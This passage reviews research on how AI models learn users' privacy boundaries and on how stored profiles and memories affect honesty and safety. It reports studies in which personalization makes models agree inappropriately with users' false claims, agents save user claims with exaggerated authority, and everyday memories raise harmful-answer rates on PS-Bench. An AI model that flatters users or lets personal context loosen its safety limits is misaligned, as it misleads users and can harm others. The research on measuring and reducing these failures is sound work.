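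In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes each question based on the user's answers so far. The researchers who developed it tried three kinds of question with GPT-4. The examples come from conversations about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| An invented case to judge | Stealing from a large company to feed a family that cannot find work |
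| A yes-or-no question | Is it ethical if you can afford the bread but the store is closed? |
| An open question | How does extreme hunger affect whether stealing bread is ethical? |

The study also covered which online articles people would like to read and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Each of 388 people spent up to five minutes on one method in one of these areas. Some answered GPT-4's questions, some wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and others labeled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments of new cases.

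GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than users' own paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted toward the score. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in all three areas, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. For articles, open questions did significantly better than having users label examples. People generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

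The paragraphs did worst on email addresses, where GPT-4's predictions were slightly less accurate with a paragraph than with no information about the user. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People who write a general rule often leave out cases they would recognize at once, and they seldom know which of their views are unusual enough to mention.

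A model can also ask its questions while the user labels examples. In Bohra, Verkes and colleagues' *BYOC* (2023), a user wants to separate important emails from spam. She has said that work emails are important and promotions are not, but an email from her doctor fits neither description. The model asks whether health emails matter, and she replies that they do, and that all her appointments do too. It then rewrites its descriptions of both categories. In a study with 30 people, classifiers built this way were right 90% of the time on average. Bohra and colleagues report that this was 15% higher than for a model given labeled examples and 23% higher than for one given only the user's own descriptions.

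### Labels, rules and prompts

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared three ways for users to state their boundaries without a model questioning them. They asked 37 non-programmers to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos about gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 comments to keep or remove, then had 15 minutes with each method to build a filter. The marked comments were later used to test the filters.

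| | Labeling | Rules | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Marks comments to keep or remove | Lists phrases and exceptions | Describes unwanted comments in ordinary language |
| What does the filtering | A simple statistical model trained on the labels | Phrase matching | GPT-4 |
| Comments reviewed, on average | 133 | 127 | 53 |
| When people found it easiest | They could recognize unwanted comments but not describe them | They wanted to avoid a particular topic or event | They had a clear and general preference |

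Prompting had the highest F1 score, about 14 points above labeling and 10 points above rules. Nearly all of the advantage came from recall, because the prompts caught many more of the comments people wanted removed. Precision was no better than with rules, and the three methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

On average, prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, and people then struggled to refine them. One participant could not get GPT-4 to distinguish minor insults from serious attacks. Many resorted to pasting misclassified comments into their prompts, which is a form of labeling.

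Each method in the comparison used a different filtering program, so the results do not show that a description reveals more about a person's boundary than labels do. GPT-4 could already recognize personal attacks, while the statistical model had to learn to do so from the labels. A fairer test would have given GPT-4 the labels too. Participants had no clear favorite among the three methods but found labeling the least frustrating.

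### How Agile Deliberation works

Labeling helps people who cannot yet describe what they want, but they may have to label many obvious cases before they reach a difficult one. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, built a system that looks for the difficult cases. They based it on interviews with five professional content moderators and on 20 definitions that moderators had written at work. The system produces a written definition, which the user can read and a model can use to classify images. For "healthy food", it works as follows:

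1. A language model splits the concept into narrower categories, such as fresh fruit, healthy drinks and fried fast food. The user looks at images of each and decides whether it belongs inside the concept, outside it or in neither list.
2. The model searches for cases that this first definition leaves unclear, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing or sweet fruit juice. Each search retrieves roughly 50 to 100 images.
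3. The system groups similar images, chooses a group, and selects a small batch that raises a single question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish can have.
4. The user labels the images. Where a label differs from the classifier's prediction, the user gives a short reason, for example that a light drizzle of cream would be fine but this salad has too much.
5. The model writes several revised definitions. The system keeps the one with the highest F1 score on all the user's labels so far, and the user can edit it before the next batch.

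To choose a group in the third step, the system gives each one a score:

usefulness so far + β√(log t / n)

Here t is the current round number and n is the number of times the user has seen that group. A group counts as useful if the user's labels corrected the classifier or came with detailed comments. The second term favors groups the user has rarely seen, and β sets how strongly. Once the user and the classifier agree about creamy sauces, the system therefore tends to move on to something else.

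Many systems ask about cases on which the classifier is unsure, giving a probability near 50%. This works well if the user is also unsure about those cases. But Wang and colleagues note that models which interpret images can be confident about cases that people find ambiguous, and unsure about cases that people find obvious. A classifier for healthy food might be unsure about a blurred photograph of an apple, but labeling the photograph would reveal nothing about what the user considers healthy. The same classifier might confidently label a salad covered in dressing "healthy" when that is a case the user needs to think about. Agile Deliberation therefore has a model compare images with the wording of the definition and pick those that are borderline in meaning.

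An assistant could do the same for "private". If Ingrid has said that her phone number is private but her work address is not, it could show her several requests for her number that differ only in who is asking. Her answers would show whether she makes an exception for a plumber or a neighbor.

### Eighteen sessions of deliberation

Nine people without moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions, one using Agile Deliberation and one in which they looked for borderline images themselves with a search engine. They worked on a different concept in each session, either healthy food or "paid to play", a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of defining the concept, they labeled 200 new images to test the classifier.

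| Group and concept | F1 with only a short description | F1 after automatic decomposition | F1 after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile Deliberation, paid to play | 48% | 53% | 59% |
| Agile Deliberation, healthy food | 48% | 50% | 58% |
| Unaided, paid to play | 43% | 47% | 51% |
| Unaided, healthy food | 82% | 78% | 79% |

Wang and colleagues report that Agile Deliberation scored 7.5% higher on average than automatic decomposition, in which a language model expanded the definition without consulting the user, and more than 3% higher than unaided deliberation. The second figure reflects the smaller of two gaps, the one for "paid to play", where F1 rose by 11 points with the system and 8 without it. For "healthy food", F1 rose by 10 points with the system and fell by 3 without it, but those two groups started so far apart that we can learn little from comparing them.

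The nine people were also divided between two concepts, so one unusual participant could have moved any of these averages. The evidence on effort is clearer. Participants found Agile Deliberation significantly less work and less stressful, and all of them preferred it. One participant who had searched for borderline images on their own said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

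### More control, but no better filter

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets users decide which mistakes to correct and how. The user labels 20 comments, and the system writes a filter description with separate rules for what to catch and what to leave alone. When the filter makes mistakes, the user can explain one or choose a pattern that several share, then pick from suggested revisions.

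In a lab study, 16 students compared Promptimizer with an automatic method that revised the filter using only their first 20 labels. After three rounds, the F1 scores were not significantly different, at 75.6% for Promptimizer and 74.9% for the automatic method. Yet all 16 students preferred Promptimizer for revising their filters and rated its revisions as more effective, although they found the work mentally demanding. Some may have judged the result by the effort they had put in. They also valued control for its own sake, which an F1 score does not measure.

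Ten YouTube creators then used Promptimizer for three weeks through a tool called Puffin. They made 41 filters. Of these, 23 caught unwanted comments such as spam and personal attacks, and 18 found comments they wanted to read, such as ideas for videos. Six of the ten were interested in continuing. However, the study required them to make a new filter every week and revise their filters at least three times, so it doesn't show how much work they would have chosen to do.

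The creators wanted closer control over filters that affected their public channels, but preferred whatever was easiest when a filter only sorted comments for their own reading. Users of a personal assistant may likewise be willing to answer questions about what it sends to other people but not about how it sorts their mail.

### Learning a boundary or shaping it

One of the creators thought he knew which comments he wanted to catch, but when he had to label some, he realized that he did not have "very clearly formed preferences". If showing him cases changed his boundary, it is unclear whether the system was learning that boundary or shaping it.

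People who evaluate the output of language models have had the same problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes participants who needed criteria to grade outputs but could not settle on the criteria until they had graded some outputs. The study calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model tended to produce.

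A user's boundary could change because she learns something or because she gets used to what the assistant does. Ingrid might see a draft that mentions her vacation dates, realize that a burglar could use them, and start to count them as private. The assistant should then follow her new boundary. But if she stops thinking of her address as private only because the assistant keeps including it in drafts, her boundary has shifted to match the assistant's behavior.

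Telling these apart is difficult. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also observed people changing their criteria, and raises the question of how much of the change is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. An assistant that asks a user about a boundary chooses what the user sees, so it could unintentionally influence the answer.

To test whether questioning changes people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the judgments of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is some evidence that the questions did not push everyone in one direction. But the comparison used group averages, which could stay the same if the questions made some people stricter and others more lenient. Writing a paragraph may also change people's preferences, so the comparison group may have been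 influenced too.

The Agile Deliberation study was designed on the assumption that asking people to define a concept changes where they draw its boundary. It did not let anyone define the same concept with both methods, because the first session would have settled the boundary and biased the second.

In Wang and colleagues' study, a classifier given only a short description of healthy food, with no input from deliberation, picked out images as healthy. People in the Agile Deliberation group agreed with about a third of its choices, while people in the unaided group agreed with nearly three quarters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the participants. But participants labeled the test images after their sessions, so examining doubtful dishes at length may have made the Agile Deliberation group stricter. With so few people, chance is at least as likely an explanation,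 and the groups for "paid to play" showed no such gap.

When people label the test examples also affects what an F1 score means. In the Agile Deliberation study, people labeled the test images at the end, so the system could have scored well either by learning their boundary or by moving them toward one that was easier to describe. In the Promptimizer study, people labeled the test comments at the start, so if someone later changed their mind for a good reason, a filter that reflected the change lost points. One participant changed several labels while revising his filter, which might be one reason Promptimizer scored no higher than the automatic method.

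A better study would have people label the same cases before and after elicitation. Some participants would label twice with no elicitation in between, since people often contradict their own earlier labels even without it. The others would see different sets of borderline cases during elicitation. For instance, half could see cases where a phone number ended up with fraudsters, and half could see cases where a delivery failed because the courier had no number to call. If the two halves then set different boundaries, the choice of cases would have influenced those boundaries.

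An assistant cannot avoid all influence on a user's boundaries. Even if it infers them silently, the user gets used to what it does without asking. A boundary that someone works out by thinking about examples is just as much their own. It matters more whether the user saw cases that pointed both ways, judged them before seeing the model's opinion, and can change the answer later.

Agile Deliberation only partly meets these conditions. It shows users a summary of why each image is ambiguous and puts the classifier's prediction and reasons beside the user's label. The study of app permissions suggested that a model's reasons can change people's judgments, so an assistant should hide its own view until the user has answered. It should also let the user withdraw old labels, because a definition that fits every label so far will partly reflect a boundary the user has since abandoned.

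### Boundaries stated in advance

A user can avoid the influence of selected cases by stating a boundary before the assistant does anything. The 450 participants in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* did this by marking which of their real personal information they did not want certain colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each of them in a group chat where other AI agents played the colleagues or relatives. Some participants' agents could see all the information, some only the unmarked items, and some no personal information.

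| Compared with an agent that saw everything | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saw only unmarked items | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Agent saw nothing personal | −2.07 | +0.97 | +0.97 |

An agent that respected the marks gained about as much trust as one that knew nothing about the user, and it could still use the unmarked information. Everyone in the study had marked items, including those whose agents ignored the marks, so the benefit came from enforcing the boundary rather than from asking people to state it.

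The study also varied how often the agent asked for approval. Some agents asked before sending each message, some never asked, and others asked only when a separate model detected something sensitive. People whose agents asked only about sensitive messages felt more in control than those whose agents asked every time. Of the people asked only about sensitive messages, 68% correctly recognized whether the agent had leaked private information, compared with 62% of those asked about every message and 58% of those never asked. With about 150 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% could be due to chance, but asking about every message brought no large benefit.

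Asking only about detected risks can let sensitive information through, because the detector missed about 16% of the messages that disclosed it. Users don't reliably notice disclosures either. Among people whose agents could see everything, 37% failed to recognize that the messages contained information they themselves had marked.

### When a question is worth asking

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement an assistant can expect from hearing the answer:

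value = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

In the earlier example of a home address, wrongly sending the address does nine units of harm and wrongly withholding it does one. If the user always answers correctly, asking avoids all the harm the assistant would expect to cause by guessing.

| Chance that the user would share | Best action without asking | Most that a question can save |
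|---|---|---|
| 10% | Withhold | 0.10 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0.50 |
| 80% | Withhold | 0.80 |
| 90% | Either | 0.90 |
| 98% | Share | 0.18 |

Asking the user is most valuable when the assistant is 90% sure what the user wants, because the two actions are then equally risky. Asking is less valuable at 50%, even though that is when the assistant is least sure. The assistant should ask only if the reduction in risk outweighs the interruption.

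Asking too many questions can make an assistant less safe as well as more annoying, because tired users may approve requests without reading them. At an 80% chance, withholding the address has an expected loss of 0.80, and sharing it has an expected loss of 1.80. If the user approves every request unread, asking has the same expected loss as sharing. Asking becomes worse than silently withholding once the user approves more than 44% of requests unread, even if the interruption itself does no harm.

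Asking better questions can reduce the burden on users. M R and colleagues removed details from image descriptions and trained a small language model to recover those details by questioning a simulated user. They then tested the model in 456 sessions with 76 people, who each tried to match a reference image. The trained model got closer to the image than the untrained one, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. But these participants had a fixed image to check their answers against, and a user who is still deciding what counts as private has no comparable reference.

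Sometimes the assistant can act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and accepting a correction. If Paul's assistant puts an email in the wrong folder, he can move it back, so a question would rarely be worth his time. He can't take back medical records the assistant has already sent, so asking before sending them is more likely to be worthwhile.

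The assistant also has to decide what to ask. *Vision* (2026) suggests a general question when the assistant is relying mainly on what most people want, and a question about the situation when it knows the user's general preference but not how it applies. With a new user, the assistant might ask whether tradespeople may have the user's phone number. If Ingrid has already said that tradespeople she has booked may have hers, the assistant only needs to ask whether she booked this plumber. A general answer can spare the user many later questions, but people's general rules have gaps, as with the email addresses, so the assistant should check the answer against a case or two before relying on it. An assistant like ARIEL, which escalates whatever it cannot decide, could sometimes ask a general question instead.

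Users could also set what *Vision* calls an "asking budget", a limit on how often the assistant may interrupt. They would probably choose very different limits. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that responses to a system's questions varied more between people than between tasks, and that people began to form preferences about how they wanted it to ask.

### Answering questions can make users less careful

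In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a drawback of asking that users may not notice. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying and installing a smart lock. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement plainly stated in the task. For example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally or hire someone, respect that choice, and still miss the installation deadline.

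People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The questions may not be the only cause, because these people also received recommendations that fit their preferences better. The problem occurred even though most of the 180 participants had said that they usually compare options and check details when they work with AI.

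A question about privacy could have the same effect. If the assistant asks Ingrid whether the plumber may have her phone number, she may say yes without noticing that the draft also mentions the week she will be away. So when the assistant asks about one personal item in a message, it should also list the others.

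## Whether adapting to the user weakens honesty and safety

A language model remembers nothing between conversations on its own, so an assistant has to store what it learns about a user and give it back to the model each time. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to extract short statements about the user from past conversations and usually put the whole list in front of each new conversation, whatever its topic. Other memory systems search the list and add only the statements that resemble the user's question.

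Ingrid's list might record that she considers her phone number private, that she rents her apartment, and that she thinks landlords always cheat their tenants. The assistant should treat her phone number as private, because that is her decision. Her opinion of landlords could be wrong. But the model receives both as lines in the same block of text and writes an answer that fits all of it. If she asks whether her landlord may charge her for a stained carpet, the model may take her side because of her opinion rather than her lease.

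This would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. Agreeing that her phone number is private would not be sycophancy, since she is entitled to decide that. A fair test therefore has to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement.

### One paragraph about the user

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built such a test from 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with one of 953 invented users. Each message contained a claim labeled as false, contested or impossible to verify. An automated grader checked whether the model had failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the human labelers' majority judgment on about 92% of a sample.

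The researchers gave 14 models the same messages, preceded by different text. The long conversations reached 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
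| A long conversation with an invented user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |
| A different user's profile | Little change |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect seems to weaken when the profile is farther from the question. After a long conversation with the same user, the profile may also add little new information.

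The result for a different user's profile shows that a profile has to fit the claim to have this effect. The messages were tailored to the profiles, so the effect would probably be smaller for ordinary questions unrelated to who the user is.

### Are human raters to blame?

Developers train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose the answer that flatters them, models will learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this tendency in three public datasets of such choices and found only a weak one. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

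There were exceptions. For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, but slightly negative in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The researchers did not train a model on these human choices, so they have not shown that human preferences cause the effect of profiles.

The researchers trained a small Llama model using an automated judge, whose scoring instructions either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. Some of the instructions explicitly rewarded validating the user's views. But the researchers had picked values likely to produce this result, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. This experiment did not involve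 profiles either, so it is still unclear why a profile makes models more agreeable.

### Warmth without agreement

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found a more reassuring result on factual questions. They tested nine models on 999 exam questions in law and philosophy, with a user who strongly believed a wrong answer. The user's belief lowered accuracy by about 14 or 15 percentage points. Adding a description of the user lowered it by only about one more point, and did not make most models agree with the wrong answer significantly more often.

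The description changed the tone of personal advice. In about 66% of comparisons, the automated judge found the personalized answer more emotionally validating than the generic one, where 50% would mean no difference. Yet the personalized answers were also more likely to challenge how users framed their problems. When users had behaved badly toward someone else, the description made the models more validating but no less likely to hold the users responsible.

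These results seem to contradict those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but the two tests differed in ways that probably explain the gap.

| | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim | A claim about facts, morals, the user or AI | A wrong answer to an exam question |
| Profile | The user whom the claim fits | Random traits, such as age, income and personality |
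| Failure | Not challenging a claim that needs correcting | Choosing the user's wrong answer |

A random personality is no reason for a model to accept a wrong answer about contract law. In this respect, the exam test resembles the condition with a different user's profile, which also had little effect.

Even when the stored information is relevant, its effect depends on the kind of question. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on which that belief would mislead it. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one 1.1% of the time when given the full conversation, and 3.5% of the time when given notes made by a memory system called Mem0. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, it did so 5.7% of the time with the full conversation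 and 41.2% with the notes.

A model that knows some chemistry can weigh that knowledge against a user's mistake, but on a moral question it may treat the user's own principle as the standard. Judgments about what is private, risky or offensive are often more like moral questions than chemistry questions, so the reassuring results from exam questions may not apply to them.

Real users' histories have a similar effect on some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models a memory profile of each person. When the models gave advice on personal conflicts, the profiles increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

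### When an agent writes down what the user claimed

The models discussed so far mostly received a profile from someone else. Many agents now write their own notes, which gives them another way to make mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs. In the first conversation, a user made a questionable claim. The researchers then erased that conversation but kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three neutral questions in a new conversation.

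In one case, the user insisted that it is never right to throw belongings away and promoted a method of cataloging everything. The agent noted that the user preferred this method. When it was later asked to write a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalog every item. The user was free to keep everything at home, but the client had asked for help with clutter.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have relied on anyway, which would exaggerate the difference. Among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. When the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, it saved them less often, and its failure rate fell from about 35% to 29% in one of the programs.

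Newer models did much better overall. In the same program, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But the newest models' answers still relied on the claim in 40.8% of runs with a saved note, compared with 16.8% of runs without one.

Agents also changed the claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference or a fact. In 25% of runs, the agent left out that the claim came from the user.

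Personal boundaries could change in the same way. Suppose Ingrid declines to give her number to one pushy salesman. An agent might record that she never shares her number, though she has no such rule. Or, if she does consider her number private, the agent might record that phone numbers are private and refuse to give a customer her shop's number.

### Personal memories and harmful requests

Even accurate notes about harmless matters can weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which compares how models respond to the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's everyday life, such as hobbies, work and plans. Nobody had tampered with the memories. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

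| Model | Without memories | With memories, across five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

These are relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. The largest is DeepSeek's rise from 9.0% to 30.9%, so the model still gave no harmful answer to most requests. All five models are older, and newer ones may resist better.

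Guo and colleagues think the memories make a harmful request look as if it has an innocent purpose. As evidence, they found that harmful answers increased mainly when the memories and the request were about related subjects. Adding memories also moved Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, which suggests that the model was less able to tell the two apart.

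### Overreach and misreading

An assistant that adapts to its user can fail in two ways that need different remedies. One is overreach, where it applies a boundary the user holds to something that boundary should not govern. Paul's assistant would overreach if it forwarded his friend's news about her divorce because Paul counts only medical records as private. The other is misreading, where it infers a boundary the user does not hold. An assistant would misread Paul if it concluded that he would share his medical records because he gives out his phone number freely. Better inference reduces misreading but does not prevent overreach, because an assistant that overreaches already understands the user's boundary correctly.

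Most of the evidence on opinions suggests that adaptation goes too far. Jain and colleagues found that political explanations mirrored users' views more only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4's understanding of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases, and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. An assistant that understands its user better may therefore be more likely to tell them what they want to hear.

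Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested the influence of users' preferences more directly. They took profiles that had produced one-sided answers and reversed the preference in each. In 94.8% of cases, the answer switched sides too. The models had identified the preferences correctly but followed them even on questions that called for a neutral answer.

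Misreading also occurs, most clearly in the notes that gave a user's claim more authority than the user had. There are also signs of it in how models use demographic facts. Kelley and Riedl found that, in debates, one model became more tentative toward a user who disagreed with it when it knew only facts such as the user's age, education and income. Those facts don't show that the person wants a softer answer, although being tentative is not the same as giving in. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a related test in which a user refers to a memory that does not exist, and the model should not treat the memory as real.

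The harmful answers in PS-Bench involve both failures. The model wrongly treats everyday facts as evidence of an innocent purpose, then relaxes a limit that should hold for everyone because of that supposed purpose.

None of these experiments gave a model a user's own definition of "private" and checked whether the model wrongly applied it to someone else's information. The evidence for overreach comes from experiments on opinions and preferences, so extending it to personal boundaries is an inference. That inference is plausible because a model that adopts a user's view of landlords has no obvious way to recognize that the user's view of privacy shouldn't apply to a friend's divorce.

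### Gating the profile by task

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants may need to withhold a user's profile, or summarize it differently, when a task calls for correcting the user. They did not test this, but other researchers have tried simple versions.

Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the user's profile and memories. This mostly stopped models from bringing up irrelevant personal details. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for avoiding them rose from 21.5% to 81%. The score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4% to 21%, still below the 55.1% the model scored when it had no information about the user.

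Pulipaka and colleagues tried filtering the memories before they reached the model. They chose scenarios that were known to cause failures, and counted a model as failing if any of three attempts failed. Their failure rates are therefore much higher than they would be in ordinary use, but the comparison between filters is still informative.

| Filter | Irrelevant memories affected the answer | Sycophantic answer | Failed to use a helpful memory |
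|---|---|---|---|
| No similarity requirement | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only memories very similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |

The strict filter prevented most sycophancy by removing nearly everything, including what the user would have wanted the assistant to remember. When a separate language model chose the memories instead, irrelevant memories caused fewer failures, but sycophancy hardly changed. We should expect this if the model selects for relevance. Ingrid's opinion of landlords can distort the answer to a question about her landlord because it is highly relevant.

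A better gate would distinguish between facts, opinions and boundaries in the user's profile. To answer the question about the carpet, the model needs the facts that Ingrid rents and what her lease allows, but not her opinion of landlords. Her boundary about sharing her phone number matters if the plumber asks for it, but should not decide whether the model gives him her neighbor's. Withholding the whole profile would be a mistake, because safe advice can depend on facts about the user, such as whether they take insulin.

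Sorting memories this way requires accurate notes. Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems often kept a user's mistaken belief but dropped the assistant's correction. When they replaced Mem0's notes with short summaries that kept both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 12.8%, and the assistant's recall of other facts improved slightly. But the summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, so they might work less well over many months.

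Users can correct notes too, but the timing matters. In simulations by Bensal and colleagues, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake before the system made its notes. Mao and colleagues had users take back a claim after the agent could already have saved it, and failures on related questions fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% in one program. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%. Telling it to treat all its notes as unverified reduced them slightly more, to 27.8%, but an assistant that doubted everything it knew about Ingrid might also doubt that her phone number is private.

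Gating doesn't have to make an assistant less pleasant to use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers written with and without memories, in cases where the memories made a substantial difference. They preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. Asking the model to personalize more made its answers less popular, and asking it to be selective helped only a little.

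### Checking safety before personalizing

An assistant could check a harmful request against a fixed limit without looking at the user's profile, and only then adapt its answer. A user's love of hiking could then affect the examples in an answer but not whether the assistant answers. OpenAI's rule that personalization should never override a principle above the guideline level requires the same priority, but a model may not follow the rule.

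Guo and colleagues tested a milder remedy. Their method looks for memories that might make a harmful request seem justified, leaves them in place, and adds a reminder not to use personal information as an excuse. With GPT-4o mini, this cut harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. In two of the three, the rate of harmful answers fell below the 23.1% the model had without any memories. One system also became slightly better at answering questions from memory, but another's score on that task fell by almost a fifth.

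A safety check that ignored the profile would miss some dangers, such as a request for a strict diet from someone who recently recovered from anorexia. The profile should therefore be able to make the assistant more careful, but not to loosen a fixed limit. This would sometimes inconvenience people with good reasons for unusual requests, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. If the rule is a default rather than a fixed limit, the nurse could explain the reason in the conversation, and the assistant could judge that explanation instead of guessing from old memories.

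The same order could protect honesty. The assistant would work out its factual answer without considering the user's opinions, then adjust the tone, level of detail and examples to suit the user. But Kelley and Riedl warn that people may take a very sympathetic answer as agreement even if its wording does not endorse their view, so the assistant would have to state any disagreement plainly as well as kindly.

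Developers could test this by reversing a user's opinions, as Wang and colleagues did, and comparing the answers. If the assistant's answer about the carpet changes when Ingrid's profile describes her as trusting landlords, her opinion has influenced an answer that should depend on her lease and the law. The answer about her phone number, however, should change when her boundary changes.
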